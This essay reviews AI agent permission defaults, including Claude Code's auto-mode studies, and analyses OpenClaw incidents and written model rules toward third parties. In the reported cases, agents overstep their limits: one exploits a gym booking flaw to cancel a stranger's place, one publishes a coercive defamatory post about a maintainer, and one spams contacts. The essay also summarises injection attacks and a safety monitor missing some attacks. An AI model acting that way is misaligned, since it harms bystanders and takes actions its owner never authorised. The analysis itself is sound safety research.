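*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Three, including OpenAI's Codex, changed files in the user's project without asking, while the other three asked first. Codex also ran commands in a restricted workspace, or *sandbox*, by default. If a command failed there, Codex offered to rerun it without the restriction.

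Letting an agent remember an approval saves time but can give it much more power than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to email a financial report. A user who clicks "Always Allow" may also be approving all future emails, with any attachment, to any recipient. Li and colleagues built a version that offered narrower permissions, such as for particular files and recipients. In a test, 16 people granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in the ordinary version, and 15 preferred the new design. The sample is tiny and the researchers were testing their own product, but narrower permissions should also protect people who might otherwise be sent somebody's private files.

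Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 cases, one cause was that users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, so a user can read the prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving. People mostly report disasters, so these counts don't measure how common such failures are.

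### Anthropic changes its default

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative called *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews most actions that could do damage and blocks those that look harmful or go beyond what the user asked for.

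Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's main subscription plans on 14 August, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's help page *permission modes*. Sessions still start by asking the user for approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records. People who had already chosen a different default could keep it.

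In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But when the agent presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. Still, the gap suggests that people give more thought to one question about the whole task than to dozens about individual commands.

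Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allowed any command or was broad enough to have much the same effect. Claude Code sets such rules aside in auto mode, so the new default restores a check that these users had removed.

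*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Because of it, auto mode should be compared with the realistic alternative, which was often a tired person or no check at all. A careful person who reads every command may still be safer than an automated check.

### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people would approve a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

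The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them caught the danger, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, using both the automated check and a person would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), only six more than the automated check alone. The person would still have faced all the interruptions. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

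The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's results did not change with session length. The testers' decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, although even fresh testers missed most of the commands.

An agent that works without interruption may do more, and so have more chances to go wrong. But the testers let through 910 dangerous commands while auto mode let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the same number got through. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes. Even if dangerous attempts rose in proportion, auto mode would still let through far fewer than the testers did.

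Claude Code's auto mode would be much less useful if it constantly blocked harmless work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

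### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model scored each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

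This evidence comes from real projects, so it usefully adds to the experiment, but it is less conclusive. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be about equally common in both groups. Users also chose their own setting at that time, and early adopters of auto mode may have been more skilled or given the agent different work.

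Anthropic also commissioned outside tests of deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with malicious instructions hidden in material it would read while working. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so this result is mostly due to the models rather than the checks. Apollo Research, another outside firm, tested the auto mode check with artificial attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

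These findings are the strongest evidence against assuming that more friction means more safety. The experiment is large, the difference it found is huge, and people's behavior in ordinary use fits the same explanation. Claude Code's old default looked cautious because it required a decision about every command, but most of those decisions gave little protection.

### What independent researchers found

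Researchers outside Anthropic have also found that users' attention is limited. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). One interviewee complained that without broader permissions "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

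About a third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, and people can read a request without understanding it. The 13.6% refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests that respondents overstated how careful they were, although the two groups may have differed.

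*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

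One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model approved some actions and the participant decided on the rest. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
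| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Asking about everything gave the best protection in this study, which seems to differ from Anthropic's result. But the comparison between the automated check and the user is misleading, because the model correctly passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. A check that refers every doubtful action to the user depends on the user answering correctly, whereas Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks the action and has the agent try something else.

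The rules did worst because most participants avoided making a firm decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The third group blocked far fewer of these actions than the others, but Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how much control people felt they had, so a feeling of control is evidently a poor measure of safety.

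Yan's participants still did much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They had only 18 actions to review, described in plain language, and supervising the assistant was their only task. Anthropic's testers were trying to write software, and some saw more than 50 prompts. The actions also differed in kind, such as an unnecessary lounge pass in Yan's study and a dangerous command in Anthropic's. But the contrast suggests that people can be useful reviewers when the questions are few and easy to understand.

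### When a person should still decide

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that humans should stay involved because an AI model has no access to what the user has left unsaid. For instance, a developer may know that a database labelled "test" contains real patients' records. If nobody has told the agent, even a perfect model reviewing its commands would lack that information.

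Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval of individual actions, and none relied on an AI model alone. Anthropic's change of default four months later weakens this part of the argument. Their point about missing information still holds, but it shows only that a person could make a better decision, and a tired person may not. Wang and colleagues themselves describe users as "OK-button machines" and want better ways of involving people, not just more prompts.

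Anthropic accepts part of their case. In March it tested the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the check missed about nine of them (17%). Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, says he switches out of auto mode and checks each step when he works on live systems (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). This account comes from Anthropic's website and is partly advertising, but the practice fits the research. A person who reviews ten important actions a week is more likely to read them than one who reviews a hundred trivial ones in a morning.

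A different approach is to let the agent work and have the user review the results before they take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. As with Claude Code's plans, the user makes one decision about something they can understand. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

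### Whose losses the figures count

Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests of auto mode described here, and it benefits if customers trust its agents to work alone for longer. The main experiment was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Developers may be more careful with their own company's systems, so many of them would probably stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. A developer would have to stop nearly nine out of ten dangerous commands to match auto mode, and the artificial setting seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

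Anthropic did not measure harm to third parties separately, which is a more important limit for them. Its severity scale gives 10 for company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code, and 7 for damage like deleting rows from a live database. These are losses to the user's own company. Outsiders may suffer too, since the rows could be customers' orders or medical appointments. But it is unclear how the scale would rate publishing one stranger's home address, which could be disastrous for that person but trivial for the company.

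The comparison of real sessions also leaves out harm that the user explicitly requested, including harm to other people. This makes sense for testing whether an agent goes beyond its instructions. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic gave hijacked agents and stolen data as examples when she discussed the main risks at a conference. Both can affect outsiders, but the account holder is usually the obvious victim.

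By default, auto mode protects other people by blocking some actions, such as stopping other users' jobs on a shared computing cluster or putting a person's email address in a public bug report. However, the user can lift many of these blocks by clearly authorising the specific action. For example, a user can allow an email address to be published by naming the address and where it should appear, and the person it belongs to has no say. Manual approval, the old default, has the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer it.

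Predicting a user's decisions doesn't solve this problem either. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data a personal assistant should share, then built a system that predicted their choices with 85% accuracy. Even a perfect version would reproduce only what the account holder wants. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant read private messages, presumably including some that other people had written in confidence.

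These limits matter more as auto mode spreads beyond programming. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed it as on by default in Claude Science, an app for researchers. The next day, the company announced that it would begin within a week to make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic says it used the earlier tests to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the figures it published in August apply only to Claude Code. Some of the other apps can connect to email and calendars, where an agent's mistakes are more likely to affect other people directly.

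Two of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already treat actions that affect other people differently. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding. When the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he switches auto mode off and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

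Both men have kept a small amount of friction where somebody else would bear the consequences. Making this the default would add few prompts to ordinary programming, though it would be more of a burden in an app used mainly for email. A system like YoloFS can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email, so a check on messages has to come before the agent sends them.

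## Personal assistant agents that act on strangers' accounts and reputations

Coding agents mostly work on files that belong to their users or their users' employers. Personal assistant agents answer email, make bookings and post online, so many of their actions immediately affect other people. In 2026, one agent running on OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant program, reportedly removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. Another published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

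### What OpenClaw does without asking

OpenClaw, originally called Clawdbot, is free, open-source software created by the programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the owner's computer, and Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that many people leave a small Mac switched on day and night for it. The owner sends it orders through a chat app such as WhatsApp. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude works out what to do, and OpenClaw gives it the tools to do it.

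In January 2026, the project's manual, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), stated that an assistant could run any command on the computer, read and change files, use online services and, if the owner had connected WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. If it controlled the owner's browser, it could also use any account logged in there. The manual warned that no setup was "perfectly secure" and advised owners to start with the least access that worked.

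The default protections in that manual were mainly meant to keep strangers from misusing the owner's agent. If an unknown person messaged the agent, it replied with a short code and ignored them until the owner approved the code. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect people the agent contacts first. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw in late January to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

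OpenClaw can ask its owner to approve commands, but by April 2026 it did not do so by default. Its *Exec approvals* described running commands on the owner's computer without approval as "now the default host behavior". "Now" suggests a recent change, so the default may have been stricter in February, when the attack on the volunteer appeared.

The project has since added several safeguards, which the November version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes. Owners can block all commands, allow only those on a list, or have OpenClaw ask about the rest. For coding, OpenClaw recommends another option, an automatic reviewer much like Claude Code's auto mode. Since August, clicking "Always allow here" has allowed only the same command in the same folder. By default, however, OpenClaw still runs commands on the owner's computer without asking.

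OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains the default by describing the product as "a personal assistant for one trusted operator". There is a reasonable case for this. People often message their assistant when they are away from the computer, and constant questions would defeat its purpose. The experiments on coding agents suggest that a tired owner would approve nearly anything. But as Boyd's contacts discovered, an agent with a trustworthy owner can still treat other people badly.

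The October version of OpenClaw's *Security* page calls the program's defaults "conservative", and most of its examples concern who can reach the agent. The same page says that, by default, an agent with the messaging tool can write to people in other conversations and on other chat services.

### The gym queue in Melbourne

Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda, already used OpenClaw to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants. In April 2026 he gave it another chore. Australia's ABC News reported the result on 10 August, and these are the events in the order that Bird described:

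1. Bird asked the agent to book him into one of his gym's popular morning classes.
2. Minutes later, the agent reported that it had found a way to book classes far earlier than the gym allowed.
3. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week. He asked whether the agent could move him to the top.
4. The agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tried this out on the person at the front of the waitlist, and the cancellation had worked, so Bird was now third.
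5. Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation. "Bad news — I can't add them back," it answered.
6. At Bird's request, the agent drafted an email warning the software provider about the flaw. Bird approved it before it went out.

The warning email is the only action by the agent that Bird is reported to have approved in advance. According to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*, the person whose place the agent cancelled would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue.

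Bird had not asked the agent to remove anyone, and he says he never intended that. But he did ask about moving to the top of a queue, which would put other people further back. When he asked, he already knew that the agent had got round one of the gym's rules. One reader of *AI Genie in the Wild*, a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), wondered why Bird was alarmed at getting roughly what he had requested.

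That reader has a point, but asking whether something is possible is not an instruction to do it. The agent could have told Bird that the only way to move him up was to cancel other people's places, and let him decide. It called the cancellation a test, but it cancelled a real person's place and had no way to restore it.

The cancellation barely helped Bird, because the two people still ahead of him had moved up too. The person who would have got the next free place lost out. The early bookings may also have harmed other members, since every place the agent reserved in a popular class left one fewer for people who waited until booking opened.

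### How reliable the story is

Almost all the evidence comes from Bird and the messages he says his agent sent him. He has deleted his blog post about the incident without explaining why, and he declined an interview with the BBC, whose report appears in Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The gym remains unnamed. The software company neither confirmed nor denied the flaw, telling ABC News only that it does not discuss specific security matters.

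Bird's employer sells AI products, and Information Age quotes a popular Reddit comment that advised taking his claims with "a huge grain of salt". Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) notes that AI companies benefit from stories about powerful agents because they suggest the technology works. Bird could also be honestly mistaken, because his account depends on an agent's description of what it had done.

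The reports disagree on whether the agent booked classes weeks or months ahead. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* places the incident in August, when it became public, while AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates it to 30 April. The title of OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) reads as if Bird lost his own booking, although the entry itself gets this right. These differences don't change the main story, but they show how little of it anyone has checked independently. It is best treated as a plausible but unconfirmed example of what an agent can do.

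### Which safeguard would have been enough

If Bird's account is accurate, several things went wrong together. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal started the incident, the agent's autonomy sped it up and the booking system's missing check made it possible. He wanted protection against all three. For this particular cancellation, though, several single safeguards would probably have been enough:

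| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the cancellation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The booking system checks who owns a reservation | Yes | Every website has to get this right |
| The agent asks before changing another person's booking | Very probably | An owner who wants the result can agree |
| The model refuses to try the flaw on a real person | Yes | Models do not refuse reliably |
| The agent has a tool that can only make bookings for Bird | Yes | Somebody has to build one for each service |
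| The agent works in a sandbox with internet access | No | The harm happens on the gym's system |

The missing check was a serious fault. Men's Fitness reports that the booking system checked permissions when someone made a reservation but apparently not when someone cancelled one. Any member with some technical skill could have exploited this without AI. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI did not create the weakness but found it faster than a person would have. The agent still made a difference, because Bird was not looking for a flaw and would probably never have found one himself.

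Fixing the booking system is the most dependable remedy because it works against every agent and every dishonest member. But Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, told ABC News that the software running the internet is full of holes, and companies will not close them all soon. An ownership check also fails when the user legitimately controls someone else's booking. The airline assistant described at the start could cancel another passenger's seat because both travellers were on the customer's reservation.

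A confirmation request would help in both cases. Bird's reaction suggests he would have refused if the agent had plainly asked whether to cancel another member's place. People rarely need to cancel a stranger's booking, so an agent could ask every time without causing much approval fatigue.

OpenClaw's approval settings might not have produced such a clear question, because they apply to commands and not to the people a command affects. As with coding agents, one broad permission could let the agent cancel a stranger's booking when the owner only meant to let it make one. It is also unclear which settings Bird had chosen, or whether the approval settings cover the kind of command the agent used to cancel the place. OpenClaw's default may therefore have contributed to the harm, but a stricter one might not have prevented it.

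A more restrained model would have prevented the harm without asking Bird anything. Steinberger told Information Age that an agent could do this with any similar software, not just OpenClaw, and that the latest models from leading companies will usually refuse. Bird's agent reportedly ran on Claude Opus 4.6, also from a leading company. The agent reportedly wrote that the system made no authorisation checks, so it had evidently recognised the flaw and used it anyway. The model's own behaviour is therefore the most troubling cause.

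A sandbox like OpenClaw's protects the owner's computer, so it would have done little for the other gym member, whose place was recorded on someone else's computer. OpenClaw's standard sandbox has no internet access, so the agent could not have booked a class from inside it. If Bird had allowed it to connect, the agent could also have sent the cancellation.

Engadget's reporter could not see how Bird might have used the agent more responsibly for the original booking, since companies constantly advertise agents for this kind of errand. Nobody would think to tell the agent not to hack the gym, which is a good reason to build that restriction into the product. This excuses Bird's first request more than his second, which he made after the agent had told him about the early bookings.

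### The Australian government's advice

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, responded the day after the ABC News report. ASD (2026) describes the incident as *specification gaming*, in which an agent technically achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended.

The definition fits Bird's account because he says he did not want the cancellation. But like direct alignment, it depends on what the user wants, so it would not cover a user who was happy to gain a place at a stranger's expense.

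The agency advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and not to give them broad access or decision-making power. It also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially those that may involve other users or outside services. Companies with online services should expect agents to find weaknesses quickly and on a large scale, and should scan their software for flaws and check who is using it.

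The advice on low-risk tasks would probably not have helped, because booking a gym class seems very low-risk. The risk came from the agent's chosen method, which Bird could not have predicted when he gave it the job. The advice about other users is much more useful, since it would have required Bird's approval before the step that harmed somebody. But it works only if the product pauses for approval, and the default is not to ask. The statement contains no specific advice for the companies and programmers who make agents, which leaves owners to supervise the software.

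### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The account was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh rejected the change, in line with a policy requiring human contribution, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. At the time, matplotlib's volunteers were dealing with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents.

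MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, responded to the rejection of its code with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, that the agent researched his past contributions to the project and used them to portray him as a hypocrite. He believes it was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. aithreatwatch reports in *Attacked by a Bot* that the post mixed real information about him with false claims.

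A gym could in principle restore a lost place in a queue, but an accusation can spread to readers who never see a correction. Shambaugh quickly recognised that an AI had written the post, and he has a blog where he can reply, but he worried that other people might not realise such a post was fake. Press coverage of the incident caused him further trouble when it included quotations from him that an AI tool had made up.

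### What the operator set up and what ran alone

The agent's owner came forward later in February but stayed anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. Longterm Wiki reproduces Shambaugh's summary of the setup. The operator had:

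- installed OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from his own files
- given the agent its own accounts, which kept his personal data from leaking
- switched between AI models from several companies

The operator says he neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it, and he has apologised (The Decoder). The agent did the research, wrote the post and decided to publish it unattended. But the operator left it running for six days after the post appeared, and Shambaugh notes that he did not explain why. Ignorance might excuse the publication, but it is a weaker excuse for those six days, when he could have checked what the agent was doing and switched it off.

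The operator's story is hard to check, and an anonymous person accused of starting a smear campaign has an obvious reason to blame the software. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that some reactions to the incident were too credulous. If the operator did suggest the attack, the incident was ordinary harassment with an unusual tool, and OpenClaw's defaults had little to do with it. Shambaugh accepts that the agent acted autonomously and calls the incident the first known case of its kind.

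A similar incident the next month makes the operator's version more believable. An agent called Tom, which had contributed to Wikipedia articles, wrote several blog posts complaining about the editors who banned it, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Two episodes cannot show how often agents retaliate against people who reject their work, because nobody knows how many agents accept rejection.

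### Whether a different default would have protected Shambaugh

The operator would probably have turned off a general rule that the agent must ask before every action, since he wanted to see what it could do without him. Bird, by contrast, wanted an errand done and showed no interest in testing the agent's independence. The operator might have kept a narrower default, in which OpenClaw held back any new public post about a named person until the owner had read it, because this would seldom have interrupted an agent whose job was to improve scientific software.

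If the operator's account is true, reading the post would have given him the chance to stop it. But people have good reasons to write about others, and the rule would frequently interrupt owners who use agents to comment on politicians. It also would not stop someone who wanted to harass Shambaugh. As with the gym booking, a model that declined to attack someone over a rejected contribution would have protected Shambaugh whatever the operator had chosen.

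The operator's precautions made his own files and accounts safer if the agent made a mistake or an attacker hijacked it. OpenClaw's January manual likewise advised owners to consider a sandbox, a separate browser profile and a separate phone number for the agent. But the operator's separate accounts also meant that Shambaugh could not tell whose agent had attacked him.

### Who could answer for the agent

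At first, Shambaugh had nobody to complain to except the agent. The companies whose models the agent used could not easily notice a problem, because the operator kept switching between them. "No one company had the full picture of what this AI was doing," Shambaugh wrote (Slashdot, *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, 2026). OpenClaw's developers had supplied free software that ran on a machine they did not control. The operator had the most power to prevent or stop the attack, but nobody could hold him to account unless he chose to identify himself.

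He eventually shut the agent down and deleted its virtual machine. This ended the immediate danger to other maintainers, but it also removed records that might have shown whether he had told the agent to write the post. OpenClaw normally keeps session transcripts on the owner's machine, so the person with the most reason to hide what happened can be the one who controls the evidence, much as an abusive partner can delete a smart home device's history.

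In the gym case, Bird's name is public, so the person whose place was cancelled could in principle ask him for an explanation. But someone who drops off a waitlist has little reason to suspect an AI agent, and this person may have assumed that the gym made a mistake. Unlike Shambaugh, who knew what had been done to him but not who was responsible, the gym member may never have learned that there was anything to complain about. How far the law and developers' own rules help such people is a separate question from whether a safer default would have prevented the harm.

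## Written rules on what an AI owes to people it does not serve

The agent that cancelled a stranger's place in the gym queue reportedly ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had already set out how it wants Claude to treat people in the stranger's position. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and priorities that the company tries to train into its models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves the same purpose for the models behind ChatGPT.

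### Whose instructions count

Both companies specify whose instructions their models are meant to follow. Such a party is called a *principal*, and Claude has three kinds: Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Everyone else is a non-principal, including other people in the conversation, other AI agents and whoever wrote the documents that Claude reads. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", a framework for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Text that the model finds on a web page or in a file has no authority by default.

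Denying outsiders authority over an agent protects the account holder. OpenAI gives the example of malicious instructions hidden in a website, and an agent that obeyed them could empty the account holder's bank account. But it also means that an outsider can't order the agent to stop. If one of the people whom Chris Boyd's OpenClaw agent spammed had replied "please stop", the reply would have been information for the agent to consider, not a command. Protection for outsiders therefore depends on what the agent owes to people whose orders it does not take.

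### Duties to everyone else

Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, or harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. When a task could hurt somebody, Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and whether the people affected agreed to the risk. Anthropic sets a higher standard for things Claude does without instructions and for harm it causes directly. The gym cancellation fails that standard on both counts, because Bird had not asked for it and the agent carried it out itself.

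OpenAI frames honesty mainly as something the model owes to the user. It protects outsiders through rules about harm, privacy and the law, and through guidance on side effects, which include unexpected effects on third parties. OpenAI wants its models to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and to get approval for those they can foresee. One of its examples of a mistake in carrying out a task is sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. Something close to this happened to Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer.

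| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose orders count | Anthropic, operators, users | OpenAI, developers, users |
| Honesty | Towards everyone Claude deals with | Mainly towards the user |
| Side effects | Special caution before destructive actions | Keep them small and get approval for known ones |

If the user approves a step that harms somebody else, the model needs some other reason to refuse. Anthropic's text gives that reason more directly, which brings it closer to what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment. However, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid causing harm itself, but generally not to intervene against harms that nobody has asked it to address.

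### Selling a car with a bad gearbox

An invented example shows where the two sets of rules agree. Dana asks an agent to sell her car. In her email, the agent finds a garage's estimate of $2,000 to replace the car's failing gearbox. The car would sell for $9,000 in good condition and $7,000 with the fault. Dana tells the agent not to mention the gearbox, and a buyer called Lee gets in touch.

If Lee asks whether the gearbox has given any trouble, the agent can't answer no under either company's rules. Anthropic's rules forbid it because Claude would be lying to someone it is dealing with, and OpenAI's because lying about a known defect to get a sale is generally fraud. If the fault were in the brakes, the danger to Lee and other people on the road would be a strong reason under both documents for the agent to refuse to continue unless Dana disclosed the fault.

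The rules are less clear if Lee never asks. In many American states, a private seller may keep quiet about a defect but may not lie about it, hide it or tell a misleading half-truth. Anthropic does not expect Claude to represent Lee's interests, so silence may be acceptable. But calling the car "a joy to drive" in an advertisement would probably break Anthropic's rule against creating false impressions through selective truths. Under OpenAI's rules, the answer depends more on whether the wording is harmful or unlawful.

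Lee might also ask for the lowest price Dana would accept. Human negotiators routinely bluff about this, and the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers treat such bluffs as ordinary bargaining. Claude may decline to answer, but it should not name a false figure. Anthropic's standard is stricter here than the rules for lawyers, so Dana may get a slightly worse price.

Silence about the gearbox moves up to $2,000 from Lee to Dana. It also affects people outside the sale. Suppose a quarter of the cars on the market have a similar fault and every agent conceals it. A buyer who knows this should offer no more than

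9,000 − 0.25 × 2,000 = $8,500

for any of them, so the owner of a sound car loses $500. The economist George Akerlof described this effect in 1970 in a famous paper on the market for "lemons", or bad cars. Many of the sellers who lose money this way may use the same company's agent as Dana. A developer can therefore defend a stricter honesty rule as good for its users as a group, even though Dana would prefer a looser one today.

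### The case for loyalty

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and company directors. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, says an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. People delegate what they lack the time or skill to do themselves, so they can't check every step. An agent that gave Lee's interests the same weight as Dana's would be of little use to her, and Lee can hire his own agent.

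In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar expect the companies that dominate search, communication and shopping, or the firms trying to replace them, to control most people's agents. Such agents could increase surveillance and make it harder to switch to a competitor. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want agents that users control and that take the user's side against platforms. To make this possible, they call for public access to computing power and capable models, common technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

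An August 2026 policy brief from Stanford warns that agents may serve their developers instead of their users. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. *Owner-Harm* defines harm to an agent's own owner and argues that safety tests neglect it. A developer could respond to incidents like the one at the gym by making its agents attentive to strangers without stopping them from losing their owners' files or money.

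An outsider's wishes don't always deserve much weight. Web browsers began blocking pop-up advertisements in the early 2000s, against the wishes of the websites that showed them. The websites were third parties, but few people would say blocking the ads wronged them.

### The case for limits

Agency law requires agents to be loyal to their principals, but it also limits that loyalty. A human agent need not obey an unlawful instruction, and one who defrauds or injures somebody is personally liable even if the principal ordered it. The principal is often liable too, so the victim may be able to sue both. If an agent makes a contract without revealing that there is a principal, the other party can hold the agent personally to it.

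These protections work poorly when the agent is software. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the program can't be liable. The victim therefore has one possible defendant instead of two, and may have none if the user is anonymous, as the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh was. There is also no human intermediary who might refuse to carry out an instruction. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people refused much more often than GPT‑4 did.

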